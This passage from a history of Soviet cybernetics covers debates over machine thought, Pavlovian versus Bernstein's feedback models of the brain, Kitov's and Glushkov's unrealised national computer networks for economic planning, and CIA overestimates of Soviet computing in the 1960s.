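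### Who took which side

Kirtchik describes the dispute as one between "philosophers", who denied that objective methods could model thought, and "cyberneticians", who believed they could, at least in principle. She also stresses that enthusiasts for cybernetics helped to reject the man-machine analogy. The positions individuals took support this second point better than the division into two camps.

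| Person | Standing in the 1960s | Could a machine think? |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | Academician, mathematician | Yes in principle, though no existing machine came close |
| Berg | Admiral and official head of Soviet cybernetics | Never |
| Kolman | Old Bolshevik philosopher, early defender of cybernetics | No, but reproducing the mind was a legitimate hypothesis |
| Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky | Specialists in machines | Not as people do |
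| Dneprov | Physicist and science-fiction writer | No |
| Ilyenkov | Unorthodox Marxist philosopher | No, because thought is social |
| Lotman | Semiotician | Start from culture, not the individual mind |

Party loyalty does not explain people's positions in this debate. Berg, who ran the official programme, and Ilyenkov, a philosopher whose Marxism departed from the approved version, both denied that computers could think. Ilyenkov's 1966 essay also came out in a volume on Lenin's theory of knowledge edited by Fedor Konstantinov, who had run *Voprosy filosofii* when it printed "Materialist". Employers' interests do not explain the positions either. Berg's council could have used the promise of thinking machines to ask for money, though a cautious patron might have avoided a promise that would alarm philosophers.

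Dialectical materialism influenced how people argued, but a Marxist could use it to support either answer. Kolman used the doctrine that quantitative change produces new qualities to insist on a break between machines and living things. Kolmogorov used the same idea when he said that enough arithmetical elements could acquire new properties. He ended his lecture with the slogan "Materialism – it's wonderful!", because science can hope to understand and imitate a finite material being. Tondl went further and compared the belief in unlimited human powers to the belief in an almighty God.

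Without Marxist premises, Zarubin's claim that thought belongs to living matter is the weakest of the arguments against machine thought, because it assumes its conclusion unless someone explains what living matter contributes. In the 1968 anthology, the biologist K. Trincher tried to explain this using thermodynamics. He argued that a machine wears out through its own work and cannot recover its lost program from its surroundings, while living things preserve and even increase their complexity over generations. But he was comparing a population of organisms with a single machine. A single animal also wears out, and a population of machines that repaired and rebuilt one another would not have to decay.

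The Hungarian philosopher András Gáspár (1976) looked back at the cruder denials of machine thought from the 1950s and early 1960s in *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* ("On the Limits of Outlook Behind the Denial of Machine Thought"). He considered them mistaken but wrote that most came from people honestly looking for an objective approach to cybernetics. His judgment fits the exchange between Kolman and Kolmogorov much better than it fits the press campaign of the early 1950s.

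Even Kolmogorov was interested in machines as assistants. He said that a mathematician first has a vague guess and then works it out exactly, and that a machine might take over the second stage by completing rough sketches and conjectured formulas. He admitted that it was still hard to imagine how. His opponents, who believed that a computer was a tool and could never think, could accept this proposal without changing their minds. Their view later set the aims of Soviet research on artificial intelligence.

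## Machine models of the brain and of thought in physiology and psychology

Soviet physiologists had a machine model of the brain long before they heard of cybernetics. Pavlov had explained learning by comparing the nervous system to a telephone network, yet "Materialist" cited him to prove that people are not machines. From the late 1950s a rival group argued that the nervous system works more like a device that corrects its own errors. Each side accused the other of reducing living things to mechanisms.

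### Pavlov's telephone exchange

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes how he studied learning by counting drops of saliva. He moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that he could collect the saliva. When he put food into the dog's mouth, saliva began to flow within one or two seconds. Pavlov called this an unconditioned reflex, because every dog has it from birth. When he started a metronome that the dog had learned to treat as a signal for food, saliva began to flow after nine seconds, and the dog produced eleven drops in 45 seconds without any food. This was a conditioned reflex, one that an animal acquires during its life. Salivating at the sight of food is also a conditioned reflex. A researcher named Zitovich raised puppies on nothing but milk and found that bread and meat did not make them salivate until they had eaten some.

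Pavlov insisted that learned responses were true reflexes. He argued that in both learned and inborn reflexes, an outside stimulus sends an impulse along a definite nerve path and the response inevitably follows. The only difference, in his view, was whether the path was complete at birth. He compared an inborn reflex to the private telephone line between his home and his laboratory, which was always ready for use. A conditioned reflex was like a call through the central exchange, which went through only after somebody had joined the wires. In the animal, the higher nerve centres make that connection.

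Pavlov compared the brain to a telephone exchange as an illustration, and his measurements do not depend on the comparison. But his followers' theory of learning fits it closely. According to *Repetition without Repetition*, an essay on motor learning for musicians, they thought repetition strengthens the nerve paths that carry impulses to the muscles, as if the brain were laying a better wire. A telephone exchange, however, cannot detect whether a call had the intended effect.

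Soviet governments supported Pavlov generously, although he criticised them. In 1921 Lenin signed a decree that honoured his work. Loosch (2012) adds in *N. A. Bernstein und die Theorie bedingter Reflexe Pawlows* that Soviet leaders especially liked his research on whether animals inherit conditioned reflexes, because they hoped it would help them breed a new Soviet man.

### Reaching for a glass

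Nikolai Bernstein, a Moscow physician who knew mathematics well, studied movement by photographing people at work. In the 1920s he recorded hammer blows and concert pianists, and used the pictures to calculate the forces at each joint. His results were hard to reconcile with the idea of a fixed connection between signal and muscle.

In the Pavlovian account, when a person reaches for a glass of water, the sight of the glass sets off impulses that move the arm. But if the person is on a boat and it tilts, the same impulses will take the hand to the wrong place. The same difficulty arises on dry land. Bernstein pointed out that the force of a muscle depends on how strongly the nerves excite it, but also on its length and how fast that length is changing. Gravity and the momentum of the moving arm add further forces. A hand also needs only six independent movements to reach any position at any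 angle, while the joints from shoulder to wrist allow at least seven, so there are endless ways to reach the same glass. The brain therefore cannot rely on one stored set of commands.

Bernstein's solution was to make the goal part of the mechanism. The brain sets a required result, here a hand around the glass. The eyes, skin and muscles signal where the hand is. The brain compares this with the required result and sends a new command based on the difference, repeating the cycle until the hand arrives. Physiologists had pictured the reflex as an arc running from a sense organ through the nerve centres to a muscle, and Bernstein closed this arc into a "reflex ring".

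Bernstein's ring works like the hand reaching for a pencil in Wiener's account, but Bernstein had formulated similar ideas in the 1930s, more than ten years before Wiener's book. *From reflectory ring to multivariable system* notes that other scholars saw the ring's similarity to an engineer's self-regulating system only after Bernstein had described it.

In the 1960s Bernstein added prediction. The passenger has to aim at where the glass will be when the hand gets there, so the brain needs a model of the future. Bernstein's last paper, which Meijer and Bongaardt republished with notes in *Bernstein's Last Paper* (1998), distinguished essential from nonessential variables. An organism does everything it can to achieve the essential ones and lets its surroundings influence the others. The passenger must keep the glass upright, for example, but can let the elbow go wherever the boat pushes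 it.

Bernstein's piano study shows why he doubted that practice just strengthens a nerve path. At a slow tempo, the forces at a pianist's elbow and wrist changed independently. Above about 400 strokes a minute, the forearm and upper arm drove the hand to and fro like a weight on a spring. A pianist who practises a fast passage slowly is therefore training a different movement. A Pavlovian could reply that slow and fast playing are separate habits, each with its own path, but then every tempo, keyboard and posture might also need its own path. Bernstein's explanation required only a goal and a way of correcting errors.

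### The session of 1950

By 1936 Bernstein had written a book criticising Pavlov's theory. According to *A historical perspective on learning* (Roby-Brami and Goasdoué, 2010), his main target was a pupil of Pavlov's who had extended the theory to thought and language. Pavlov died in February 1936, when the book was in proof, and Bernstein withdrew it because he thought it wrong to argue with an opponent who could not answer. One of Bernstein's students kept the proofs and published them in 2003.

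In 1947 Bernstein won a Stalin Prize for another book, on the construction of movement. In 1949, during the campaign against "cosmopolitans", critics accused him of violating Party principles. In 1950 the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held a joint session that made Pavlov's teaching official doctrine. Bernstein lost his post and his laboratory. Meijer and Bongaardt attribute the dismissal to his clash with Pavlov's followers, but the 1949 accusations also had an antisemitic purpose, so his theory was probably not the only reason.

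The session also damaged psychology. In May 1962 scientists and philosophers met in Moscow to review its effects, and O. A. Krylov and V. I. Chumak reported on the meeting in the journal of Pavlovian physiology. In their report, available in English in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Translations on Higher Nervous Activity*, they praised the 1950 session but admitted that administrative orders had often replaced persuasion and experiment. They wrote that psychology had largely lost its right to exist apart from physiology, and that scientists had accepted everything in Pavlov as beyond question, including his guesses and passing remarks.

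In 1953 "Materialist" based his case against thinking computers on the second signal system. By 1962 Krylov and Chumak were writing that scientists still had to prove that the human brain contains separate systems for things and for words. Part of the argument still holds, because people use language and computers of 1953 did not. But "Materialist" had presented an untested hypothesis as settled science.

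### Two machines, one insult

Bernstein regained a research post after Stalin's death, and the new standing of cybernetics gave him allies. The mathematician Israel Gelfand and the physicist Mikhail Tsetlin worked with him and started a seminar for mathematicians and biologists. Like the geneticists who took refuge in cybernetics, Bernstein could develop his ideas among people his opponents did not control.

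At the 1962 meeting Bernstein proposed replacing the reflex arc with a ring and found little in the Russian classics except "classical mechanicism". Most speakers in the discussion protested sharply. Bernstein had also described an organism as overcoming its environment to carry out a programme of development. A critic named Zubkov asked who had written this programme and placed it in living matter, "as if in a cybernetics machine". The question was fair, and a geneticist could have answered that natural selection had produced the programme and that chromosomes carry it, but Lysenko was still powerful in Soviet biology.

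Pyotr Anokhin, a former pupil of Pavlov, proposed something similar and met with a milder response. He added a fourth part to the reflex, the "action acceptor", which compares the result of an act with the expected result. Several Pavlovians objected that Pavlov and his predecessors had already covered this, but Krylov and Chumak called the action acceptor a step forward. They also reported the meeting's conclusion that denying the reflex principle meant denying the materialist theory of knowledge. Feedback was therefore acceptable as an addition to Pavlov's theory but not as a replacement for it, which is how Bernstein had presented it.

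Mikhail Bongard, who worked on pattern recognition by computer, suggested testing theories of the brain by building models. He argued that nobody could build a device out of artificial conditioned reflexes that learned as people do, so the reflex theory could not explain human learning. Krylov and Chumak replied that he underestimated the special qualities of living structures, but they did not name one that would make the difference. Bongard's argument is also weak because a failure to build something may only show the limits of the builder. Roby-Brami and Goasdoué trace a line from Pavlov through the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb to artificial neural networks. Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another. Most modern networks learn by adjusting their connections to reduce their errors, so they share features with both Pavlov's model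 and Bernstein's.

Gerovitch (2003), in *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology*, argues that this was a clash between two machine metaphors. The Pavlovians thought of nervous activity as a telephone switchboard. Their opponents compared the body to a servomechanism, a self-correcting device like Wiener's gun turret, and the brain to a computer. Each side called the other mechanistic but did not see its own comparison that way. Bernstein himself wrote in 1958 that physiologists often "unwittingly modeled life processes in the image of contemporary engineering achievements". Baryshnikov (2023), in *Body and Mind through the Lens of Mechanistic Metaphors*, finds that theories of mind in other periods were also connected to the engineering of their day.

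Gerovitch's argument explains the insults better than the theories. Bernstein arrived at the ring model, which is based on feedback, by measuring movements before Soviet scientists had heard of cybernetics, though engineers had long used feedback in steam engine governors. An idea's origin in engineering also doesn't determine whether it is true. Physiologists could discover by experiment that the switchboard model describes a dog's salivation fairly well but a hand's reaching movements badly.

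The telephone exchange and the servomechanism also have different implications for behaviour. A telephone exchange does nothing until somebody calls. In his last paper, Bernstein complained that the reflex theory turned an organism into a "semiautomatic machine" driven by its environment. A servomechanism works towards a goal, but an engineer has chosen that goal. Bernstein wanted to explain how animals set their own goals, which neither machine could do. He thought that only living things, and some recent artificial systems copied from them, could model the future.

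Official philosophy could not settle the dispute, because both sides claimed its support. The 1962 meeting equated materialism with the reflex, while Bernstein wrote in 1966 that dialectical materialism had replaced the old mechanical kind and that his own theory was dialectical.

### Algorithms for pupils

Psychologists had their own reasons to welcome cybernetics, which offered them methods and an institutional home outside Pavlovian physiology. In 1962 Berg's Council on Cybernetics opened a psychology section, whose members treated the mind as something that codes, transforms and transmits information. The Party's concern with automation also helped psychologists. At its 1966 congress, leaders predicted that automatic machinery would make physical work obsolete and increase the need for highly qualified workers. Psychologists were soon studying "creative thinking", meaning the ability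 to solve unfamiliar problems.

Boris Lomov's laboratory in Leningrad measured how long operators took to process a given number of bits through sight, hearing or touch. He wanted to know which control-room tasks to give to machines and which to people. Measuring both in the same units did not imply that they think alike. At the 1962 meeting the psychologist Aleksei Leontiev and his colleague Panov argued that people and machines think differently. A computer translates by recoding one set of numbers into another, they said, whereas a person translates the meaning. This was true of the translation programs of the time. They added that nobody could say what the limits were of machines, or of people who used them.

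The psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, who later influenced Soviet work on artificial intelligence, criticized Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for treating their Logic Theory Machine as a model of human thought without doing enough experiments on people. The program proved theorems by breaking a problem into smaller ones and using rules of thumb to limit the options it tried. Pushkin filmed the eyes of chess players looking for a winning combination and found that their gaze kept returning to the same few pieces. He concluded that players first build a mental model of how the pieces relate to one another, rather than simply narrowing down a list of moves. The experiment is good evidence that people attend to relations between pieces, but it is weaker evidence against Newell and Simon, because a player testing moves one by one might also keep looking back at the pieces involved.

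Lev Landa, who worked with Pushkin in the Council's psychology section, wrote algorithms for people to follow. One of his tasks was to teach schoolchildren to sort sentences into five grammatical types. He used Shannon's formula to find the order of questions that would remove the most uncertainty in the fewest steps. If all five types are equally common, a pupil who checks for one type at a time needs 2.8 questions on average, while a pupil whose first question separates two types from the other three needs 2.4. Landa based his own calculation on the features of Russian sentences and concluded that pupils should start by asking whether the sentence has a subject.

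He did not think that all thinking works like this, and sorted problems by how far a rule can determine the solution:

| Kind of problem | What the solver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Follows rules that fix every step | Finding a common denominator |
| Semi-algorithmic | Tries options within a known range | The kind of search that Newell and Simon described |
| Semi-heuristic | Looks beyond the problem as given, with help from experience | The Huckleberry Finn problem, for somebody who has met a similar case |
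| Heuristic | Finds a new range of possibilities | The same problem, for a beginner |

Landa took the Huckleberry Finn problem from the German psychologist Karl Duncker. A woman suspects that a visitor dressed as a girl is a boy and has to find a way to tell. The problem does not limit where she should look, so she has to think of situations in which boys and girls of the time would behave differently. Landa argued that this step is not a search through given options. For such problems he gave only hints, such as "recall a similar problem".

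The historian Ekaterina Babintseva writes in *Learning With Machines* that Landa thought deductive logic could not capture creative thinking. He never put his hints into formal notation, but this does not show that it was impossible. He was writing for people, who did not need the notation, so he never had to find out whether a machine could follow the hints.

Soviet psychologists' treatment of the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner shows how far the official position had moved since 1950. Skinner had devised programmed instruction, which takes pupils through a subject in small steps and lets them continue only after a correct answer. Soviet educators liked the method but objected that behaviourism blurred the line between human thought and simple reflexes, though behaviourists had built on Pavlov's work. They kept the method but replaced Skinner's theory with cybernetics, which also dealt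 with feedback and control and was by then respectable enough to make an American technique acceptable.

Babintseva argues that American and Soviet researchers reached much the same idea of creativity, the ability to solve given problems within rules that others have set. Landa's career supports her argument. He left for New York in 1976 and used his theory to write training materials for clerks in banks and insurance companies.

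## Computers to run the planned economy, 1959–1970

In 1962 Berg wrote that machines would never think, but he also promised that they would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control" for the Soviet economy. The two claims were consistent because Soviet cyberneticists believed that planning needed prompt figures, fast corrections and an enormous amount of arithmetic, all of which a computer could provide without thinking. Their plans for the economy met little of the philosophical opposition that Kolmogorov had faced, but officials, generals and economists still stopped most of them.

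### Kitov's two letters

Others had suggested using computers for planning before Kitov. In October 1956 Bruk, whose laboratory had built the M-1, proposed a hierarchical network of machines to collect, transmit and process economic data. In December 1957 the Academy's leaders told the Party in a secret report that computers could make planning decisions hundreds of times faster. Peters nevertheless credits Kitov with the first proposal anywhere for a nationwide civilian computer network, because he worked out the idea in far more detail.

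Kitov wrote to Khrushchev on 7 January 1959, and Shilov and Kitov print the letter in full. He argued that cutting office staff saved very little, because dismissed officials found similar jobs elsewhere, while bad accounting and planning cost the country enormous sums. He proposed installing computers in the largest factories and ministries, linking them in groups, and then joining the groups in a single system. He expected resistance from people whose jobs the machines would replace, so he asked for a state body with the power to impose automation. He warned that the work was doomed if institutions could decide for themselves whether they needed it.

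Leonid Brezhnev, then a secretary of the Central Committee, called Kitov in to discuss the letter. By Kitov's account, Brezhnev said that when the Party had a problem, it gathered leading workers and collective farmers, talked it over and decided. Kitov asked what Brezhnev would do if he fell ill. Brezhnev still ordered a commission under Berg, which approved the proposals. The commission was hardly independent, because Kitov's letter had named Berg as one of two men suited to lead the work. In December 1959 the government ordered the development of new computers for planning and statistics, but it did not approve a national network.

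That autumn Kitov had sent Khrushchev a second plan, about 200 pages long and top secret, which colleagues called the "Red Book". He proposed computer centres that would serve both the army and the economy. Military staff would run them, because he trusted their discipline, and hidden lines would connect the centres to civilian stations that collected data. He expected this to save a great deal of money, because defence work would fill the machines only in wartime and they could do economic calculations in peacetime.

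Kitov began the plan by criticising the Defence Ministry for being slow to adopt computers, and the Central Committee sent the plan to that ministry for an opinion. A commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky rejected it. Kitov recalled the officers protesting that the army would not carry out any economic tasks. In June 1960 he lost his Party membership and his post at the military computer centre he had founded. His accusers said he had ignored the Party's leading role and slandered the military leadership.

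The commission's official reason was that one network could not do both jobs efficiently. This objection has some force, because planners need computers most during a war, when Kitov's centres would have switched to defence. Kitov thought the real reason was that many people in power feared losing their jobs to the machines. Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, says that the military did not want civilian work done on military facilities. Nobody in this dispute seems to have asked whether computers resemble brains.

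### The economy as a feedback system

Kitov went on publishing with help from Berg and Lyapunov. In 1960 the three wrote in *Kommunist*, the Party's main journal, that computers would cut the time needed to plan supplies from three or four months to three days. They predicted that computers would also halve the management staff and reduce the costs of the supply system to a fifth. They had no working system on which to base these forecasts.

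In October 1961 Berg's Council published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, to coincide with the Party's Twenty-Second Congress. In it Kitov, whom the Party had expelled sixteen months earlier, called automated management the most important link in building communism and described the economy as "a complex cybernetic system" made up of many connected control loops. The Congress adopted a Party Programme that promised wide use of cybernetics and computers in industry, transport, research, planning and accounting. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism", and CIA analysts were soon writing anxious reports about the plans.

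A planned economy works roughly like a control system. The plan sets a target, as a gunner orders an angle for a turret. Factories report what they produce, and planners compare the results with the target and send out corrections. In the Soviet Union these steps already existed on paper, and one owner, the state, controlled all of them. Berg, Kitov and Lyapunov argued that this gave socialism an advantage, because under capitalism each company could automate only its own management. Bruk thought the existing system responded quickly but lacked feedback. Long delays were also a problem. If an order for more steel takes effect months after a shortage begins, the steel may arrive when nobody needs it, just as Wiener's turret swings past its mark when a correction comes late.

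The planners also needed to know how industries depend on one another. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, that a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and that the country wants 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal for other uses. If S and C are the total amounts to produce, then

S = 90 + 0.1C

C = 50 + 0.5S

The answer is 100 tonnes of each. Anyone can solve this by hand for two products, but a national plan covers thousands, and each one adds an equation. For n products, a standard method of solving the equations takes about n³/3 multiplications. Even if each multiplication took a single instruction, a STRELA, at 2,000 instructions a second, would have needed almost two days for 1,000 products and more than five years for 10,000. This explains why planners wanted faster computers and why the promises of 1960 were premature.

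One weakness of the comparison with a turret is that a factory manager who has missed his target, unlike the gauge on a gun, has good reason to report false output. Faster computers could not solve this problem. According to Baltic Worlds, Wiener saw another danger, that a state could throw society out of balance by controlling the means of communication.

Khrushchev liked the comparison for a different reason. He had adopted the cyberneticists' interest in control but not Wiener's belief in free communication. In March 1963 he told a meeting of writers and artists that communism would be an orderly, organised society based on automation and cybernetics, not one of absolute freedom. If a single screw worked wrongly, he said, the whole installation would stop.

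### Glushkov's network

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up Kitov's idea. In October 1962 he warned in *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, that without a radical change of method, planning would occupy the entire adult population by 1980. His network had not been built by then, and most adults still did other work, though a defender of his forecast could reply that the planners had coped by planning less exactly. In November 1962 Keldysh introduced Glushkov to Alexei Kosygin, a deputy head of the government, who gave him full support.

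Glushkov's plan had several names and versions. The best known is OGAS, from the Russian for "national automated system", while the first detailed draft, which a commission under him finished in 1964, used the name "Unified State Network of Computer Centres". A later version of 1975 was much larger:

| | 1964 draft | 1975 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom level | 6,000 local centres to collect data and do the first processing | 22,500 centres at single enterprises |
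| Middle level | 50 centres in large cities | 2,500 centres for groups of enterprises and 200 shared centres in large cities |
| Top level | One centre in Moscow to run the network and inform the government | A national system above the shared centres |
| Cost | About 5 billion roubles | 40 billion roubles |
| Completion | 1975 | 1990 |

Glushkov's network would let a factory report its figures once, instead of separately to the bodies responsible for planning, supply, statistics and finance, as the existing rules required. The local centre would check and process the figures, which would then go into central data banks. Officials anywhere in the country could look them up after the system had automatically checked their right to see them. The draft banned economic information from circulating outside the network, because Glushkov's commission wanted to stop officials from altering figures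 as they passed them upwards. The ban would have dealt with that kind of falsification, but a factory could still have entered false figures.

The commission estimated that the network would need 300,000 trained specialists and would free about a million people in accounting, planning and management for work in production. Glushkov also wanted to abolish paper money and make all payments electronic, which he thought would severely limit theft, bribery and speculation. Keldysh advised him to leave this out because it would arouse "unnecessary emotions". Glushkov sent the proposal to the Central Committee in a separate note, and the Party never approved it.

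### The machines they had

In 1963 the Academy created the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow to develop computerised management for the whole economy. Its staff worked in a few crowded rooms, and its own building was not finished until the mid-1970s. In 1967 the institute received its first computer, a Ural-14B, which Baltic Worlds describes as slow, unreliable and short of memory. The institute had no room for the machine and installed it in a local secondary school. Because the Ural could not run even a few experimental simulations alone, the institute connected it to a more powerful BESM-6 at its Leningrad branch, forming its first "network".

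Other places had few computers to connect. Lithuania had nine in 1968. Most of the so-called computer centres had only one machine, and organisations that managed to get one did not want to share it with outsiders.

The armed forces were much better equipped. After studying the American air defence system SAGE, the Soviet Union began building three computer networks, for air defence, missile defence and tracking objects in space. In the mid-1960s economists from the institute tried to persuade the Defence Ministry to open its network to civilian work. The ministry replied that it received all the money it asked for, while the economists received none: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The reply makes sense as budget politics, since the ministry had nothing to gain from sharing. Its networks were also secret, expensive and hard to adapt to civilian use.

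The institute soon dropped the national management system and concentrated on mathematical models of an optimal economy, which it could develop with very few computers. An institution with poor equipment might choose such work regardless of what its members believe about machines.

### Who resisted, and why

Glushkov presented the 1964 draft to the government in July 1965. He had designed it for Khrushchev's system, in which regional councils managed industry. But Khrushchev had lost power in October 1964, and the new leaders were abolishing the councils and bringing back ministries for separate industries, so they rejected the regional design.

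The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning committee, then fought over what remained. The Statistical Administration wanted a network organised by region, while Gosplan wanted one organised by groups of industries. A 1966 decree gave the Statistical Administration the national network but told the ministries to build their own computer centres, so neither side had to give way. By 1970 more than 400 separate management systems had appeared, and no data network connected them.

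According to an article by Gerovitch that Shilov and Kitov reprint, ministry officials and factory managers had several reasons to dislike Glushkov's plan. It would have exposed inefficiency, taken away their control over information and threatened their jobs. Their later behaviour supports this explanation. Once they saw that they could have computers without sharing any data, they bought them eagerly, and from 1971 to 1975 the number of management systems grew almost sevenfold. People who objected to computers on philosophical grounds would have objected to these systems too.

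The Party's failure to welcome Glushkov's proposal to abolish money also counts against the view that doctrine was driving decisions. Marxists expected a communist society to do without money, and in 1961 Khrushchev had promised to build communism soon. Gerovitch argues that if ideology had been decisive, the Party should have welcomed the proposal. This evidence is not conclusive, since a sincere communist could think electronic payments impractical in a country with so few computers.

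Some opponents did use ideological language. Economists who wanted to use mathematics held their first national conference in April 1960, after two years and twelve postponements. At discussions of Kitov's plan, officials asked where it left the leading role of the Communist Party. Others expressed the same worry more plainly, asking who these people were that would decide for them. By 1967 some 250 organisations were applying cybernetic methods to economics, so the doctrinal objection to mathematics had largely disappeared before the network failed.

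The liberal economists had better arguments than the ministries. They wanted factories to respond to prices and profits and to make more of their own decisions. They thought Glushkov's network would preserve central control and use up money that reform needed, and they doubted that anyone could build a reliable mathematical model of a whole economy. They also argued that as long as factories and offices could manipulate the figures, computers would only produce wrong answers faster. The economists were promoting a rival programme, so they too had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about false data is sound, and Glushkov had only partly answered it.

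Glushkov tried again at the end of the 1960s, when news of the American computer network ARPANET revived official interest. This time he proposed to link the systems that ministries and factories already had, without changing who reported to whom. On 1 October 1970 he told the Politburo that if it did not approve the full plan, economic difficulties later in the decade would force it to return to the question. The Politburo approved a reduced version that replaced the proposed powerful state committee with a modest department, and the national management system with more computer centres and more separate systems for factories.

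The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the plan as a threat to his ministry. Gerovitch reports a rumour that Kosygin, who now headed the government, feared that the Central Committee would use OGAS to supervise his ministers. Kosygin had backed Glushkov in 1962, before he held that post, so his change of mind would fit his new position. But the evidence is only a rumour, and he also had reason to doubt the plan because its costs were large and uncertain. Glushkov himself once estimated at least 100 billion roubles, twenty times the 1964 figure.

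### Two explanations of the failure

Gerovitch argues that the network failed because its designers tied it to a reform of the whole system of government. They believed local systems would only strengthen the old methods, so they wanted a complete network, ordered from above. The parts were therefore of little use until everything was finished, and the officials whose power the network would reduce had to agree to build it. The ministries, as its users, eventually turned the single network into what he calls a patchwork. In the United States, by contrast, ARPANET began with the small aim of sharing computers among research groups.

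Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, puts more weight on unregulated competition between Soviet institutions, which fought over resources instead of cooperating. In his later book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, he argues that ARPANET grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research, which reverses the usual picture of American competition and Soviet central control.

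The two explanations share most of their facts but imply different remedies. If Gerovitch is right, a modest network that left power where it was could have succeeded, whereas Peters's account implies that even a modest network needed somebody who could make rival offices work together. The record partly supports both. In the 1970s separate networks appeared for civil aviation, weather forecasting, banking and scientific research, each within one field. Shared centres, which depended on cooperation between institutions, did badly. Only 21 opened between 1976 and 1985, and because the telephone lines were poor, their customers brought in punched cards and carried away printouts.

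Technology also mattered, as the poor lines show. Peters concludes that institutions mattered far more, but Yee (2017) notes in a review, also titled *How Not to Network a Nation*, that Peters's book is not about networking technology at all. Gerovitch points out that Soviet engineers overcame greater difficulties in building nuclear weapons and spacecraft, so the state could have solved the network's technical problems had it given them the same priority. A *Times Higher Education* review of the same title contrasts the rigid, many-layered Soviet design with the flexible Western networks of the time and suggests that ARPANET's arrival in 1969 ended the Soviet project. The contrast is fair, but the conclusion is doubtful, because ARPANET gave Glushkov the chance to bring his plan back to the Politburo.

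### The missed chance

Many Russian engineers and writers remember OGAS as a missed chance to save the Soviet economy. In the volume that Shilov and Kitov edited, T. P. Danko writes that the inertia of the Soviet system led first to Kitov's personal tragedy and, thirty years later, to the collapse of the country. The Russian sociologist Roman Abramov argues that this story is a technocratic myth.

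The charge is largely justified. The story depends on the idea that the economy's main problem was calculation, and that the right machines would have solved it if bureaucrats had not interfered. It leaves out the liberal economists, who had reasons for doubting the plan that had nothing to do with protecting jobs or budgets. It is also very hard to disprove, because nobody built the whole network, and believers can treat every disappointing partial system as proof that the country needed the complete one.

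In October 1985 Kitov wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Party leader, that the separate management systems had not brought the expected benefits because nobody had coordinated them. He repeated his 1959 request for a state body with the power to impose automation, this time directly under the Politburo. A Party official thanked him by telephone and said that the Politburo had other work to do. The official refused Kitov's request for a written answer, saying that this was not their custom.

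Kitov may have been right about coordination. The military networks and the civilian networks of the 1970s are good evidence that Soviet engineers could have connected far more computers than they did. There is much less reason to think that connecting them would have rescued central planning, because sending false reports to Moscow within seconds would not have made them accurate.

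## The American fear of Soviet cybernetics, 1961–1966

While ministries in Moscow were stalling Kitov's and Glushkov's networks, intelligence analysts in Washington were warning that the Soviet Union might win the Cold War with such networks. The analysts worked without censorship and had read a great deal of Soviet work, but they badly misjudged what the Soviet state would do. Gerovitch reconstructs the episode in Baltic Worlds, largely from papers in the John F. Kennedy Library. The CIA has since declassified several of the analysts' reports.

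### From a CIA branch to the President

In August 1961, two months before the Party Congress that promised wide use of cybernetics, CIA researchers reported that the Soviets were ready to use its methods "for the shaping of society as a whole". The agency set up a special branch to study the subject. Some people outside the agency were also worried. Reviewing *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* for an American journal in 1963, the management theorist Donald Malcolm suggested that Khrushchev might have been thinking partly of cybernetics when he threatened to "bury" the West.

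John J. Ford headed the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 he took the warning to Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, and other senior officials at the home of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. He held their attention until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

Two days later Ford sent a summary of his unfinished talk to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. He said the communist countries had a joint programme to win the East–West conflict through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it. His task force feared automation would raise Soviet output enough to disrupt world markets, and automated teaching would help bring up a "New Communist Man".

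Schlesinger went further in a letter to Robert Kennedy on 20 October. By 1970, he wrote, the Soviet Union might manage whole groups of industries through feedback and "self-teaching computers". If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished". He was not an engineer, and he was writing in the middle of the missile crisis, which probably affected his tone. In November he raised the matter with the President, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare American and Soviet work.

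### What the analysts claimed and what existed

The CIA continued to issue warnings while the panel was at work and after it stopped meeting. In February 1964 the CIA sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people in the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies. Gerovitch compares claims from this report and two later ones with the actual state of Soviet computing.

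| Report | Claim | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| February 1964 | Architects and engineers were planning the Moscow centre of an "automated economic information system", on a site already chosen | The institute responsible had a few rooms and no computer |
| January 1965 | Local centres were beginning to feed results to one another and to a central computer, with regional links due by 1967 | No network joined the centres, and the institute received its first computer in 1967 |
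| October 1966 | 350 computer centres might become nodes in the government's "nervous system" | Centres rarely had more than one machine |

The claim about the Moscow site may have been literally true, since the institute eventually got its own building and plans for it may well have been under way in 1964. But the analysts were wrong to treat plans for a building as evidence that a national network would follow.

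The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported that the number of centres had risen from 240 to 350 in a year. The analysts explained in a footnote that the extra 110 were centres "built or identified" in 1965, so some of the apparent growth may have come from learning about centres that had been open for years. The count also did not measure whether any of the centres could exchange data.

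The CIA analysts gave other reasons for caution. They wrote that the Soviets were at an early stage in developing the network and that Soviet industry was weak at producing computers. Americans who attended a September 1965 conference on automatic control in Odessa thought most Soviet computer control was still being planned or in limited use. Yet in the same report the analysts described the network as "known to be under construction" and concluded that the whole programme was accelerating markedly.

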